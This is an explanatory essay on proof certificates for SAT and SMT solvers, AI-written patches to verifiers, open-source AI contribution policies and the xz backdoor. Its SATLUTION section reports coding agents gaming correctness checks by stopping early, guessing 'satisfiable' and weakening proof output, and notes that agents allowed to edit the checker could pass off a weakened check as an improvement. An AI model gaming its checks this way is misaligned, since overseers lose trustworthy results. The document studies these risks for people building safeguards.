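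To avoid trying every assignment of truth values one at a time, a solver learns a new clause whenever a series of guesses leads to a contradiction. The clause rules out that mistake in future. A certificate in the DRAT format is mostly an ordered list of these learned clauses. The last is the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy because it contains no alternatives.

Here is a small unsatisfiable formula:

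1. a or b
2. a or not-b
3. not-a or b
4. not-a or not-b

A DRAT certificate for it could add the clause "a" and then the empty clause. To test the first addition, the checker assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true and clause 2 forces b to be false, so a must be true. To test the empty clause, the checker starts with a set to true. Clause 3 then forces b to be true and clause 4 forces b to be false, so no solution exists. Both tests use only unit propagation, the rule that if all but one of the alternatives in a clause are ruled out, the remaining one must hold.

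Some techniques add clauses that don't follow from the formula. If a problem is symmetric, for instance, a solver may look for only one of two mirror-image solutions. DRAT (short for "deletion, resolution asymmetric tautology") allows a new clause C if one of its alternatives, l, passes a check against every clause D in the current list that contains not-l. Merging C with D, leaving out l and not-l, must give a clause that passes the unit propagation test. Any solution that violates C can then be turned into one that satisfies C by switching l to true. Adding C may therefore lose some solutions, but it can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

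The "deletion" in the name refers to lines that make the checker drop a clause. Dropping a clause can only add solutions, so it can't produce a false "unsatisfiable", and it greatly reduces the checker's work.

Even so, checking a DRAT certificate can take as long as solving the problem did. The file doesn't record which earlier clauses justify each new one, so the checker has to search for them, perhaps among millions. The LRAT format adds this information. In the example, an LRAT file would number the new clause "a" as clause 5 and list clauses 1 and 2 as its reasons, then list 5, 3 and 4 for the empty clause. The checker looks up the listed clauses in order instead of searching. An LRAT checker can be so simple that several teams have proved theirs correct.

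An LRAT file is larger than the DRAT file for the same proof because it contains extra information. Some solvers, such as CaDiCaL, write LRAT directly. For others, a separate tool converts DRAT to LRAT. Nobody needs to trust that tool either, because the LRAT checker will reject a bad conversion.

Proof files can get very large. In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a SAT solver to test whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be colored with two colors so that no a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all have the same color. They found a coloring for n = 7,824 and proved that none exists for n = 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes.

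If users of a SAT solver check its certificates, a patch that changes how the solver guesses, learns or simplifies formulas can't make them accept a wrong "unsatisfiable". This requires the checker to read the original formula from the user's own file. If it read a version that the solver had already processed, a bug in the processing would go unnoticed.

### SMT certificates and their gaps

An SMT solver usually has a SAT solver inside it. Suppose a formula requires x = y, y = z and x ≠ z. The SAT solver treats "x = y", "y = z" and "x = z" as three unrelated true-or-false variables, and sets the first two to true and the third to false. A second component, which applies the rules of equality, rejects this assignment because the first two equations imply the third. The SAT solver adds this implication as a new clause, called a theory lemma, and then finds that the formula has no solution.

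A complete certificate therefore has to justify the theory lemmas as well as the SAT solver's part. It also has to cover everything the solver did to the formula before the search began, which in real solvers includes a lot of rewriting. DRAT can't express most of this. Even when a solver translates fixed-width numbers into individual bits and leaves the rest to a SAT solver, a DRAT proof doesn't show that the translation was correct.

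Alethe is a format that covers these extra steps. Each line of a proof states a conclusion, the rule that gives it, and the earlier lines it depends on. The solvers veriT and cvc5 can write Alethe proofs. The checker Carcara can check them, and Isabelle can check many of them. For linear arithmetic on real numbers, a line can include multipliers so that the checker doesn't have to work out why the inequalities conflict. If a formula requires both x > 3 and 2x < 5, the multipliers are 2 and 1. The checker doubles the first inequality to get 2x > 6, then combines it with the second to get 6 < 5, which is false.

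Integer arithmetic is harder to check because Alethe has a rule that lets a solver assert some conflicts between integer inequalities without justifying them. The checker then has to search for a justification itself, call another solver, or leave the step unproved. Alethe covers equality, linear arithmetic and quantifiers best, and mostly doesn't cover strings or nonlinear arithmetic.

The developers of cvc5 also have their own format, the Cooperating Proof Calculus. Its checker, Ethos, reads the rules of the calculus from a separate file and checks the proof against them. This makes it easier to cover more kinds of formula, including arrays, strings and fixed-width numbers, but puts the rules file in the trusted base. If somebody adds a wrong rule, Ethos will accept false proofs even if its own code is correct. Where cvc5 has no detailed justification for a step, it can write a "trust"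 step instead, and Ethos reports the proof as incomplete. Users should expect this mainly in floating-point arithmetic and parts of nonlinear arithmetic.

Z3 is further from this goal than cvc5. It has been able to output proofs in its own format since 2008, and Isabelle can replay many of them. But some of Z3's proof rules compress a lot of rewriting into one line, so a program that replays the proof has to find the missing steps. Z3 can also produce a newer DRAT-style log with hints about the theory lemmas. Z3 can check this log itself, but the check isn't independent because Z3 uses its own solver for any step it has no specific check for. No small program can check everything that Z3 can solve. Users of Dafny, F* and Verus could send the same formulas to cvc5 and ask for a certificate, but cvc5 won't solve all of them, especially since programmers have usually adjusted their code until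 Z3 succeeds.

A maintainer of cvc5 can often treat a patch to the search code as low risk for users who insist on complete proofs, but a maintainer of Z3 generally can't.

### LLM2SMT, a solver with no human-written code

Janota and Olšák had an agent, Claude Code running the Sonnet 4.6 model, build their solver, including the code that produces certificates. The solver handles equality, as in the example above, and functions constrained only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. They gave the agent instructions, a paper describing a standard algorithm, and sometimes an input that had produced a wrong answer, but inspected very little of the code.

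The first version couldn't handle "and", "or" and "not". The agent had also written a crude SAT solver, although it had been told to use CaDiCaL. A later, worse bug affected some formulas that passed Boolean values to functions. The solver could treat "true" and "false" as the same value, which led it to answer "unsatisfiable" wrongly. Random testing against another solver exposed the bug, and the agent fixed it.

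The finished solver solved nearly as many problems from a standard benchmark set as Z3 and cvc5. With 180 seconds for each problem, it solved 7,468, compared with 7,500 for Z3 and 7,494 for cvc5. After receiving a short description of the difficulty, the agent also devised an effective shortcut for a family of problems known to be slow. When both branches of an "or" lead to the same equation, the solver adds that equation to the formula at the start.

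The certificates went much worse. For each "unsatisfiable" answer, the solver was supposed to write a Lean file with a theorem for each theory lemma and a final proof of False that combined them. Here is what happened when Janota and Olšák ran the files through Lean, with the solver's preprocessing turned on:

| Result | Number of files |
|---|---|
| Lean accepted the proof | 285 |
| The tactic for theory lemmas failed | 2,244 |
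| Time ran out | 1,314 |
| Lean reached its limit on computation | 240 |
| Lean ran out of stack memory | 86 |

Lean accepted 285 of 4,169 attempts, or about 7%. Janota's *We Built a Competitive SMT Solver with Zero Human-Written Code* gives the number of attempts as 3,969, which also comes to about 7%. With preprocessing turned off, Lean accepted only 259.

Part of the explanation is that the files left Lean's own tactics to prove each lemma and the final step, rather than giving detailed certificates. This can work if every lemma is easy, but the agent had trouble judging which steps Lean could prove on its own and which needed to be spelled out. For the problems that used the new shortcut, Janota and Olšák eventually had to write an example proof by hand, which the agent then generalized. They note that Lean isn't especially suited to this job and that others have developed better methods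 for SMT proofs. The 7% is therefore a poor guide to what a solver could achieve with a format like Alethe.

Janota and Olšák found no erroneous proofs, which is mildly reassuring. The 3,884 failures give little evidence either way, because when a tactic fails to prove a lemma, the lemma may be false or just too hard for the tactic. The main reason to believe most of the solver's answers is that they passed testing against other solvers.

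The 285 successes also depend on more than Lean's kernel. The agent's code wrote the original formula into the Lean file as a set of axioms. If that code mistranslated the formula into something stronger, Lean could correctly accept a proof of False that doesn't show the user's formula is unsatisfiable. A SAT checker avoids this by reading the user's file directly. The tactic that closes the final proof calls CaDiCaL and checks its LRAT certificate with compiled code, so the result normally relies on Lean's compiler too.

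A project offered this solver could reasonably accept it for uses that require a certificate for each answer, once people had reviewed the code that translates the formula. The project would then treat every uncertified "unsatisfiable" as "don't know". With the current version, that would discard most of the answers and make a solver that nearly matched Z3 much less useful. Using the uncertified answers would require trusting either the code or the tests. Agents may generally find it easier to write a fast solver than one that can certify its answers, but one case study with one model from early 2026 can't establish that.

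The number of accepted certificates would be a useful measure of later patches. If a new shortcut solves 50 more benchmarks but Lean can no longer check 100 of the old answers, a project that relies on certificates has fewer usable answers than before.

### Did AI-evolved SAT solvers have to supply certificates?

The best-documented case is SATLUTION, a system from NVIDIA that repeatedly rewrites SAT solvers to make them faster. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) started it with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each of 70 rounds, one Claude model planned changes and another edited the code. Three of the resulting solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 2025 competition's problems, while the top two human-designed entries solved 334 and 331 on the same machines.

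SATLUTION did require certificates. Each new solver version first had to compile and get through 115 simple formulas. It then ran on a larger set of problems with known answers. When the solver answered "satisfiable", the system substituted its values into the formula. When it answered "unsatisfiable", an external checker had to accept a DRAT proof. The system rejected any version that gave a wrong answer or an invalid proof. In all, four versions failed these correctness checks, another 11 crashed on some problems, and nine were much slower.

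Written rules telling the agents what a correct solver must do seem to have mattered. In an early trial without them, Yu and colleagues ran 20 rounds, of which seven failed and eight produced much slower solvers. The agents tried shortcuts such as stopping early and guessing that a formula was satisfiable, and some of their edits accidentally weakened the solver's proof output. People wrote or chose the DRAT checker and the program that measured performance, and both were outside the agents' code. If the agents had been allowed to edit the checker, weakening it would have looked like an improvement.

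No version that passed the checks gave a wrong answer on the competition problems, which is good evidence that the solvers are reliable but doesn't guarantee correct answers on new formulas. The proof checks came before the performance runs, for which Yu and colleagues describe comparing answers with known results. Someone who uses one of these solvers on a new problem has no known result to compare with, so they still need to run a DRAT checker on the proof. With that check, it matters much less that the agents added more than 10,000 lines, or that their changes are so entangled that Yu and colleagues found it hard to measure the effect of any one of them.

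Earlier projects changed smaller parts of the solver. *AutoSAT* (2024) had language models adjust or replace heuristics, the rules that decide what a solver tries next. *SolSearch* (Sheng and Huang, 2025) had a model modify solver code by trial and error, and reports an 11% improvement in Z3's score on a standard measure of speed. A correct change to a heuristic affects only the order of the search, but an agent can get the change wrong. For pure SAT formulas, a maintainer can check such a patch with the DRAT test SATLUTION used. No equally complete test of Z3's proofs exists for patches that speed up its handling of arithmetic or strings, so somebody has to review the code.

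## Setting rules for patches written with AI

Agents can write patches much faster than maintainers can review them, so many projects have adopted rules that a patch must meet before review. The rules usually cover whether contributors must disclose their use of AI, who is responsible for mistakes, and whether an agent may submit work by itself.

Most of these rules come from the compiler and operating system projects that verifiers depend on. Lean turns its programs into C, which a compiler such as GCC or LLVM's Clang turns into machine code. Nanoda is written in Rust, whose compiler also uses LLVM. Many people run all of this on Linux. The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system and is unrelated to a proof kernel.

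The table compares six sets of rules on using large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind coding agents. Four are the policies of the Rust project (*LLM Usage Policy*), LLVM (*AI Tool Use Policy*), GCC (*AI Policy*) and the Linux distribution Fedora (*AI-Assisted Contributions Policy*, Brooks 2025). The Linux kernel's rules are in two documents, *AI Coding Assistants* and *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*. The sixth set is Helwer's April 2026 proposal, *Request for comment*, for the proof manager of TLA+, a language for specifying how systems should behave. The proof manager splits a TLA+ proof into smaller claims and passes them to other provers.

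| Rules | Must contributors disclose AI use? | Who answers for the patch? | May an agent submit by itself? | Special rule for soundness-critical code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust project | Yes, for nearly all AI output that others see | The contributor | No. A person must first find a willing reviewer and must write the description. | Bars LLM-written changes, except from the project's own members |
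| LLVM | Yes, if a substantial part is AI-generated | The contributor, who must be able to answer questions | No, apart from one approved bot for build files | None |
| GCC | Yes, with a tag | A person who understands the change | No | None, but GCC declines most AI-written code except tests |
| Linux kernel | Yes, though maintainers disagree about how | The person who signs off the patch | No | None, but each maintainer may reject the patch or ask for extra testing |
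| Brooks (Fedora) | Yes, if a significant part is unchanged AI output | The contributor | Not addressed directly | None |
| Helwer (TLA+, proposal) | Yes, including the model version | The submitter, as in Linux | Not addressed directly, but people must handle all design discussion | None |

All six make a person responsible, but only Rust has a separate rule for soundness.

Brief searches found few published rules on AI-written patches for verifiers themselves, and none for Lean's own repository, Rocq or Agda. Such rules may still exist, and the searches didn't cover Isabelle, cvc5 or seL4, an operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof. Staff at the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, can already refuse outside contributions that don't fit their plans under its general contribution rules, so they could turn away an AI-written patch without a special rule. In *Rejecting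 AI-generated code*, a thread on the forum of the programming language OCaml, JF linked to a list of projects that refuse such code, including Idris, a programming language in which people can also write proofs.

### Rust's rule on soundness-critical code

Rust is designed so that ordinary code can't corrupt memory. Programmers can mark a section as "unsafe" and take responsibility for its memory safety, but elsewhere they rely on the compiler. A soundness bug breaks this guarantee, for example by causing the compiler to accept a program that it should have rejected.

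Five of the Rust project's teams adopted its LLM policy in August 2026. Nelson (2026), who wrote the original version, explains in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that a polished patch used to show that somebody had put effort into it and understood it, so reviewers were reluctant to close one. With LLMs, polish no longer shows either. The project also had 1,281 open patches at the time, and some newcomers had offered risky changes to the compiler's optimizer as their first contribution.

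People may use an LLM to answer questions, find bugs or check their work, "But not to create." Code is a partial exception, which the project calls an experiment. An LLM-written code change has to meet five conditions:

- **Pre-arranged:** a reviewer has agreed beforehand to look at an LLM-written patch.
- **Non-critical:** the patch is extremely unlikely to introduce a soundness bug.
- **High-quality:** it meets at least the standard for other patches.
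- **Well-tested:** it covers every edge case that the author or reviewer can think of. If the affected code has no tests, the author must write some or close the patch.
- **Well-reviewed:** the author and reviewer both commit to understanding the code fully.

The project exempts members of the Rust organization from the second condition because it trusts them to judge for themselves. The policy still strongly discourages them from using the exemption, on the grounds that LLMs are very good at writing plausible code and "soundness is hard to test."

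Other Rust documents are stricter. *Reviewing with LLMs* requires reviewers to close an LLM-written patch that affects soundness unless the author is a member with experience in that part of the compiler. *Writing LLM-created code* tells authors to write soundness-critical code themselves, along with the comments that explain why each unsafe section is correct. *Agent instructions*, written for coding agents that work on the repository, has no such exemption. An agent fixing a soundness-sensitive bug may find or write a test that fails because of the bug, but must then stop, no matter who is directing it. An experienced member who wanted to use the exemption would have to override these instructions.

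The instructions sort patches by what the code does. Anything that computes or transforms types, constants, memory layout or generated code counts as soundness-sensitive, even if the patch is tiny or only fixes a crash. Agents must treat doubtful cases as sensitive too. This seems sensible because, in the Lean fixes from the summer of 2026, a patch's subject was a poor guide to whether it affected soundness.

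In doubtful cases, reviewers should apply a simpler test and refuse LLM-written code in parts of the compiler where "wrong code does not look wrong." Proof kernels have plenty of such code. For example, the missing check in Lean's issue #14484 caused no trouble for proofs that weren't written to exploit it.

A rule like this would exclude a lot of code. The Rust reviewing guide notes that almost all of the compiler is relevant to soundness, though the repository also contains documentation tools, build scripts and other code that mostly isn't. In an SMT solver, the rule would bar LLM-written changes to nearly all of the solving code, unless users checked a certificate for every "unsatisfiable" answer.

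Under the policy, the project also stops merging LLM-written patches if they make up more than half of those merged in a six-week window. The pause lasts at least ten days and continues until the share falls below half. Members discuss the patches in a private channel to learn whether contributors are doing useful work and coming back.

The policy doesn't cover outside code included in the repository. LLVM, which generates the machine code for most Rust programs, has its own policy, with no special rule for soundness. An LLM-written error in LLVM could therefore reach Rust's users even if everybody followed Rust's policy. *LLM Usage*, the policy for Rust's mistake-flagging tool Clippy, adopts the same rules as Rust's policy, and Clippy's team plans to define "critical" more precisely.

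### Making a person answer for the patch

Linux contributors end a patch with a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to submit it. AI agents must not add this line. Whoever adds it must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. A maintainer may reject a patch without detailed review if its author can't explain and defend it. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) reports that this policy came out of a 2025 meeting of maintainers and shipped with Linux 7.0. Gentoo and NetBSD are stricter. Gentoo banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and NetBSD requires its core developers to approve them in writing.

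An AI assistant used to find and fix a Linux bug must try to reproduce any nontrivial bug, write a fix, test it, and report anything it couldn't do, but it must leave the submission to a person. The Linux kernel document requires a fix because an assistant that can find a bug can, it says, nearly always fix it. Rust's agents, by contrast, must stop after writing the failing test if the bug is soundness-sensitive. Linux maintainers were losing time to unverified reports, whereas Rust's teams are more worried about fixes that look right but are wrong. The second worry seems more serious for a proof kernel. A test that exposes the bug is useful whoever wrote it, and a maintainer who understands the proof kernel can often write the fix.

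LLVM's policy is mainly about reviewers' time. Its "golden rule" is that reviewing a patch shouldn't cost the project more than it gains from having the patch. Agents may not act without human approval, and contributors may not use AI on issues that the project sets aside for beginners to learn from.

LLVM gives the example of a good AI-assisted patch that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimization preserves a program's meaning. Of the six policies, this one comes closest to accepting checkable evidence in place of trust in the author. However, Alive2 relies on Z3, so the evidence depends on Z3's answer being correct.

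Contributors disagreed widely about an earlier draft, *LLVM AI tool policy: start small, no slop* (2025). The draft asked newcomers to keep their first patches under 150 lines of new code, not counting tests, while the adopted policy just tells them to start small. One participant wanted a complete ban, because neither the author nor the reviewer can tell whether an LLM has copied code with an incompatible license. The same participant said the rules might backfire if an employee submitted a poor AI-written patch. Two maintainers could label it a waste of time and stop reviewing, leaving only the author's coworker, whose managers require everyone to use AI. The coworker could then approve the patch, making it ready to merge.

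GCC declines "legally significant" AI-generated contributions, which roughly means anything long enough for copyright to matter. It makes an exception for test cases, and Rust's policy also leaves room for AI-written tests. GCC's rule would keep most AI-written code out of a proof kernel, as Rust's would, although it isn't about soundness. GCC plans to review its policy by the start of 2027.

Fedora also restricts the use of AI in reviewing contributions. Reviewers may use it for analysis and suggestions, but not to make the sole or final judgment on a matter of substance. Automated tests may still settle objective technical questions. A proof checker's result would presumably count as such a test, but an LLM's opinion that a kernel patch looks correct would not.

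### What contributors have to disclose

Even people who favor disclosure disagree about what reviewers need to know. Linux originally asked for an "Assisted-by" line with the name and version of the AI model. In July 2026, Brauner proposed dropping the model's name because he considered it free advertising for software companies and of little or no use to reviewers (*coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, 2026). According to the message forwarding his patch, at least one maintainer was already deleting "Assisted-by" lines before applying patches.

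The next day, Jeff Layton (2026) proposed removing the requirement altogether in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. In the email thread, Layton argued that tracking AI use wasn't productive until developers knew what they wanted to do with the information and how to make it more reliable. Another developer replied that the kernel's general guidelines would still call for disclosure. The kernel's document on AI assistants no longer has a section on the tag. Under the general guidelines, contributors should say which tools they used, which parts of the patch the tools affected, and how they tested the patch.

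Rust's guide for authors is closer to this second approach. The project wants to know whether the LLM came up with the idea or only implemented it, and doesn't care which model it was. The guide's examples of bad disclosures include a line that just lists Claude as a co-author. A good disclosure explains, for example, that the contributor wrote the code by hand and an LLM then noticed an unused field.

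Knowing what the LLM decided seems more useful to somebody reviewing a verifier than knowing the model's version. If an LLM chose a new simplification rule, the reviewer needs to ask whether the rule is valid. If the contributor chose the rule and the LLM only wrote the code, the reviewer can concentrate on whether the code matches the rule. The model's version could still help later if maintainers found that one model made the same mistake repeatedly and wanted to find its other patches.

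*A Proposal for Voluntary AI Disclosure in OCaml Code* would record AI use in the code itself, with four labels: no AI, AI-assisted, AI-generated with human review, and autonomous. Unlabeled code would count as "unknown". Disclosure can also become a nuisance. A participant in an LLVM discussion, *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, asked whether a contributor would have to report reading a search engine's automatic summary of some Python documentation.

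### How Z3 uses coding agents

Z3's developers have been much more willing to merge AI-written code. GitHub's Copilot agent is the listed author of many commits, including several that change how Z3 solves formulas, not just its automation files.

One such commit, in the public log of Z3, dates from May 27, 2026. It added support for an operator called "choice". Given a property P, choice(P) stands for some value that has the property, if there is one. Copilot's patch makes the solver assume the following for each use of the operator:

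for every x, P(x) ⟹ P(choice(P))

Without the "if" part, the solver would assume P(choice(P)) even when no value has the property. That assumption would be a contradiction, and the solver could then wrongly answer "unsatisfiable". Copilot's version is correct, but a slip this small in an agent's patch could make a solver unsound.

Z3's log for July 13 has another example (#10105). Z3 was running forever on some formulas involving mod(x, y), the remainder when x is divided by y. Copilot added two simplifications. The first replaces mod(a + k·y, y) with mod(a, y), where k is a whole number. The second replaces mod(mod(x, y), y) with mod(x, y), but only if y isn't zero.

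The exception is needed because the SMT standard doesn't fix the value of mod(x, 0). A solver has to allow it to be any function of x, and applying such a function twice may give a different result from applying it once. Without the exception, Z3 might have reported "unsatisfiable" for a formula that has a solution.

Copilot handled this correctly, and the commit message explains why the first rule also works when y is zero. But the three regression tests listed in the message cover only the first rule and a case where y is 3, so they would still pass if a later patch removed the exception.

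Two other patches that month list Copilot as co-author with Nikolaj Bjørner, one of Z3's creators. The first, on July 12, added a rule about divisibility (#10107). According to its message, two of Z3's arithmetic solvers were compared on 350 generated formulas and never disagreed. The second, on July 14, added a related rule for remainders (#10119). With that rule, Z3 solved two problems from the F* verification language in 0.7 and 1.6 seconds, where it had previously timed out at 300 seconds. F* users can therefore benefit directly from AI-assisted work on Z3, but their proofs may also come to depend on it.

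The log doesn't show how carefully a person reviewed each patch. For the patches with Bjørner, the co-author line doesn't show which parts Copilot wrote, and Rust's guide rejects this type of disclosure. Copilot also wrote about 35 entries in the release notes for version 4.17.0. These entries cover three fixes for soundness bugs in optimization problems, so anyone who uses the notes to find soundness-critical changes is relying partly on an agent's summary.

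Z3's *Soundness Bug Detector & Reproducer* (2026), another agent, has a much narrower job. Added on January 21, it runs every day and when somebody files a relevant issue. It extracts the formula from the report, runs Z3 on it with several settings, and posts a comment on whether the bug appears. Its instructions forbid it to fix bugs, commit code or close issues. This is a fairly safe use of an agent, since a maintainer can rerun the formula. The main risk is that a maintainer dismisses a real bug because the agent couldn't reproduce it.

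Nobody in these commit messages, policies or discussions traces a soundness bug in an established verifier to an AI-written patch, though there may have been one. To find out, somebody would have to find the commit that introduced each soundness bug and check who wrote it. Z3's agent is told to look for that commit only if time permits. Agents can write unsound solver code. The solver that Janota and Olšák had an agent build gave wrong "unsatisfiable" answers until random testing exposed the bug, but it was a new program with no users.

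### Should it matter how somebody wrote a patch?

Many contributors think reviewers should judge only the patch itself. In the forum thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* (2026), a contributor of more than 100 patches to Rust over a decade objected that the new rules presume LLM-assisted work is inferior. They believed LLMs had improved their patches, and found it patronizing to have a request for review end up in a mentoring channel. Another participant replied that the contributor had managed for years without LLMs and could do so again while the project tried out its rules.

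Users of Mathlib, Lean's community library, had a similar argument in September 2025. Rothgang (2025), in *policy proposal*, suggested that contributors disclose AI use because people and AI make different types of mistakes, so he would review their patches differently. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa answered that nobody asks whether a contributor had help from a friend. Bryan Gin-ge Chen, a Mathlib maintainer, said he hoped to see a friend's help acknowledged too, because it affects what reviewers look for and what feedback is worth giving. Rothgang posted a draft policy in December and was still revising it in January 2026.

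Yakov Pechersky suggested in the same discussion that contributors should at least disclose when AI wrote a new definition or the statement of a lemma. This makes sense because the kernel checks proofs, but not whether a definition means what its name suggests. The case for judging the patch alone is strongest when a program can check the result, as with a change to a SAT solver whose users check every certificate. A patch to a proof kernel depends much more on human reviewers, who can use any information about where mistakes are likely.

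Helwer's proposal for the TLA+ proof manager would allow AI-written code under rules like those of Linux. But he thinks the core TLA+ tools shouldn't contain any, because the real goal should be for the people who work on the tools to understand them better. He argues that reviewing an LLM's patch doesn't give people the same understanding as writing the code. He expects that LLMs would bring more features and bug fixes in the short term, but that people would gradually become less able to contribute.

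If Helwer is right, a project could merge only correct patches and still leave its maintainers unable to judge the next one. That would be a serious problem for guaranteed-safe AI, where people are supposed to trust the verifier because they understand it. The problem is probably worse for a program like Z3 than for a 300-line Metamath checker, which a maintainer could rewrite from scratch to learn how it works.

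Tom (2026) wrote to the developers of GHC, the Haskell compiler used to build Agda, and wondered whether some people are uncomfortable only with knowing that an LLM wrote the code, if they couldn't tell by reading it. Helwer's argument also helps with this question. On his account, the harm is in what maintainers fail to learn, so it could occur even if the code looked normal.

Helwer offers this as a prediction and gives no measurements. A participant in the OCaml thread gives a single, similar anecdote from their own company, where one division switched to AI-written code. The code passed its tests, but it had serious security flaws and the developers no longer understood what they were delivering. Rust's requirement that both author and reviewer fully understand a patch partly answers Helwer, but he would presumably doubt that reading is enough. The requirement also leaves open how anyone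 would know that they had understood the patch.

### Rules that nobody can enforce

Reviewers have no reliable way to tell whether a contributor has used an LLM without mentioning it. One of the maintainers of OCaml, the language in which Rocq and HOL Light are written, raised this problem in the thread that JF started. The maintainer thought that hunting for secret AI use would exhaust reviewers, and preferred rules about quality and a requirement to be open about tools. OCaml's own policy rules out "low-effort productions of code that contributors do not understand". The maintainers could turn down bad patches even before they had written rules. According to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, they rejected that patch because of copyright, a lack of people to review it, and a poor fit with the project's practices.

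The same maintainer also teaches, and has noticed that some clever, well-meaning students ignore a ban on AI in take-home work. The ban seems as odd to them as a ban on automatic indentation, so they don't feel they are cheating. Contributors who think this way may fail to disclose AI use without meaning to deceive anyone.

Rust's policy acknowledges that many of its rules can't be enforced. It aims "to remove plausible deniability", so that people must either follow the policy or knowingly break it. Nelson adds that a clear rule lets moderators identify a violation from what somebody did, and consider intent only when deciding how to respond. The form for submitting a patch will ask whether the contributor used an LLM. A false answer violates the code of conduct and can lead to a warning and eventually a ban. Reviewers don't have to look for undisclosed LLM use, and they may not treat writing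 style as evidence of it, partly because this would lead to false accusations against people who speak English as a second language.

This works well for contributors who don't think the rule applies to them, because a direct question is hard to overlook. It does less to reduce the incentive to lie. Niels Voss warned in the Mathlib discussion that contributors will stop disclosing AI use if reviewers penalize patches for it. Rust's policy creates this incentive in soundness-critical code, where disclosure matters most. A newcomer whose LLM-written patch would be closed if they disclosed its origin might get it merged by lying.

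Most newcomers will probably tell the truth, so the policy may work well enough for them. But someone who wanted to plant a bug in a verifier would answer "no" when asked whether they used AI, perhaps under a false identity built up over years.

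## Deciding whom to trust with commit rights after the xz backdoor

An attacker spent years building a false identity, Jia Tan, to gain control of xz, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Jia Tan began sending patches in 2021, became a maintainer, and in 2024 released two versions with a backdoor, which is hidden code that lets an attacker in.

xz isn't a verifier, but many verifiers are in a similar position, because a lot of people rely on them and very few know the code well. Contribution rules also do little about an attacker like Tan. They mostly cover what strangers may submit, whereas someone with commit rights can merge patches directly, including their own.

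### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the xz file format with others' help between 2005 and 2008, and he was still maintaining the project, unpaid, when Tan arrived. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from emails and the project's history. Tan's first patch, in October 2021, added a settings file for text editors. The second fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. More patches followed, and they look harmless even in hindsight.

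In April 2022, someone calling himself Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that one of Tan's patches was taking too long, although Collin had already merged four others. In May, someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anybody was maintaining the Java version of xz. Collin apologized for being slow. When the complaints continued, he explained that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Ens sympathized and suggested that Collin hand part of the project to someone else. Kumar asked why Tan couldn't commit the patch directly. Cox thinks Kumar and Ens were probably invented to put pressure on Collin, since many of the email addresses involved never appeared anywhere else online.

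Tan took on more of the project in ways that a helpful colleague might have. At the end of June, Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". By December 30, 14 months after the first patch, Tan was merging changes directly, and in March 2023 he or she published a release. Tan then arranged to receive bug reports from Google's fuzzing service, and in January 2024 moved the project's web page to a site Tan could control.

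### The backdoor and the slow logins

Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora often build a program from a release archive that the maintainer prepares, rather than from the public source repository. These archives commonly include build files that aren't in the repository, so an extra file doesn't look suspicious.

Tan split the backdoor between the two. Most of it went into the repository in February 2024, hidden in binary test files. The project's notes already said that many of its test files had no readable source, so nobody was likely to examine them closely. The rest was a modified build script, which Tan put only in the archive. Someone could have read the entire repository without seeing the part that activated the hidden code. (Whether reproducible builds would have exposed this is a question about releases, which a later section covers.)

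Most Linux servers use OpenSSH for remote logins. OpenSSH doesn't use xz itself, but Debian and several other distributions modify it in a way that loads xz's library. On those systems, the backdoor let the attacker run commands without logging in.

Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes noticing odd symptoms over several weeks on a development version of Debian. Logins used a lot of processor time, and a memory-checking tool reported errors. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new version of xz, up from 0.3 seconds. He first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's copy, then traced the problem to xz itself. He warned Debian privately on March 28 and published his findings the next day, five weeks after the first bad release.

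By then, the bad versions had mostly reached only pre-release distributions. Tan and some apparent accomplices had been trying to spread them further. Tan emailed a Fedora packager, and a "Hans Jansen", who had no online presence apart from some xz patches in 2023, asked Debian to adopt the newest version. Tan had also published a second release that dealt with the memory errors. Freund, who stresses that he isn't a security researcher, writes that one slow step in the backdoor made him investigate. If that step had been faster, the attack might well have reached ordinary servers.

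### Which safeguards did Tan get past?

| Safeguard | What happened in the xz case |
|---|---|
| Review of a newcomer's patches | Collin reviewed Tan's early patches and merged them. They were fine. |
| Approval by a second person | Tan could merge the test files alone. |
| Signed releases | Tan signed the bad archives with the key that users expected. |
| Automated testing | Tan received the fuzzing reports and had turned off a feature that the backdoor later used in the fuzzing builds. |
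| Comparison of the archive with the repository | Nobody is known to have made one before Freund investigated. |
| Checks by Linux distributions | Debian and Fedora accepted the bad versions into their pre-release systems. |
| Users noticing odd behavior | Freund noticed the slow logins. |

O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* notes that most attackers of this kind slip bad code past a maintainer, but the xz attacker inserted a corrupt maintainer. Several of the safeguards in the table then depended on that maintainer, Tan.

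Collin, writing as Larhzu in *xz backdoor*, says that only he ever had access to the project's main website and the code repository on it. After the backdoor was discovered, he moved xz back there, reviewed the code, and published clean releases in May 2024. This seems like a good reason not to give one person all the rights to merge patches, publish releases, run the website and receive security reports, even if that person is willing to do all the work.

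### How many people can look after a verifier?

Outsiders can't easily find out who can merge patches into a verifier. GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, doesn't show the public a list. Cox could tell that Tan had commit rights only after Tan used them.

The number that matters most is how many people could both merge a kernel patch and explain why it is correct. Funding and leadership are easier to find out, but they don't show that number. The Lean FRO is a nonprofit that pays its developers, and a second expert, Breitner, read at least one kernel fix in July 2026. Z3 began at Microsoft Research, and Bjørner, one of its creators, was still working on its arithmetic code in July 2026. University groups lead cvc5's development. HOL Light has depended heavily on its author, John Harrison, and small independent checkers often have a single main developer.

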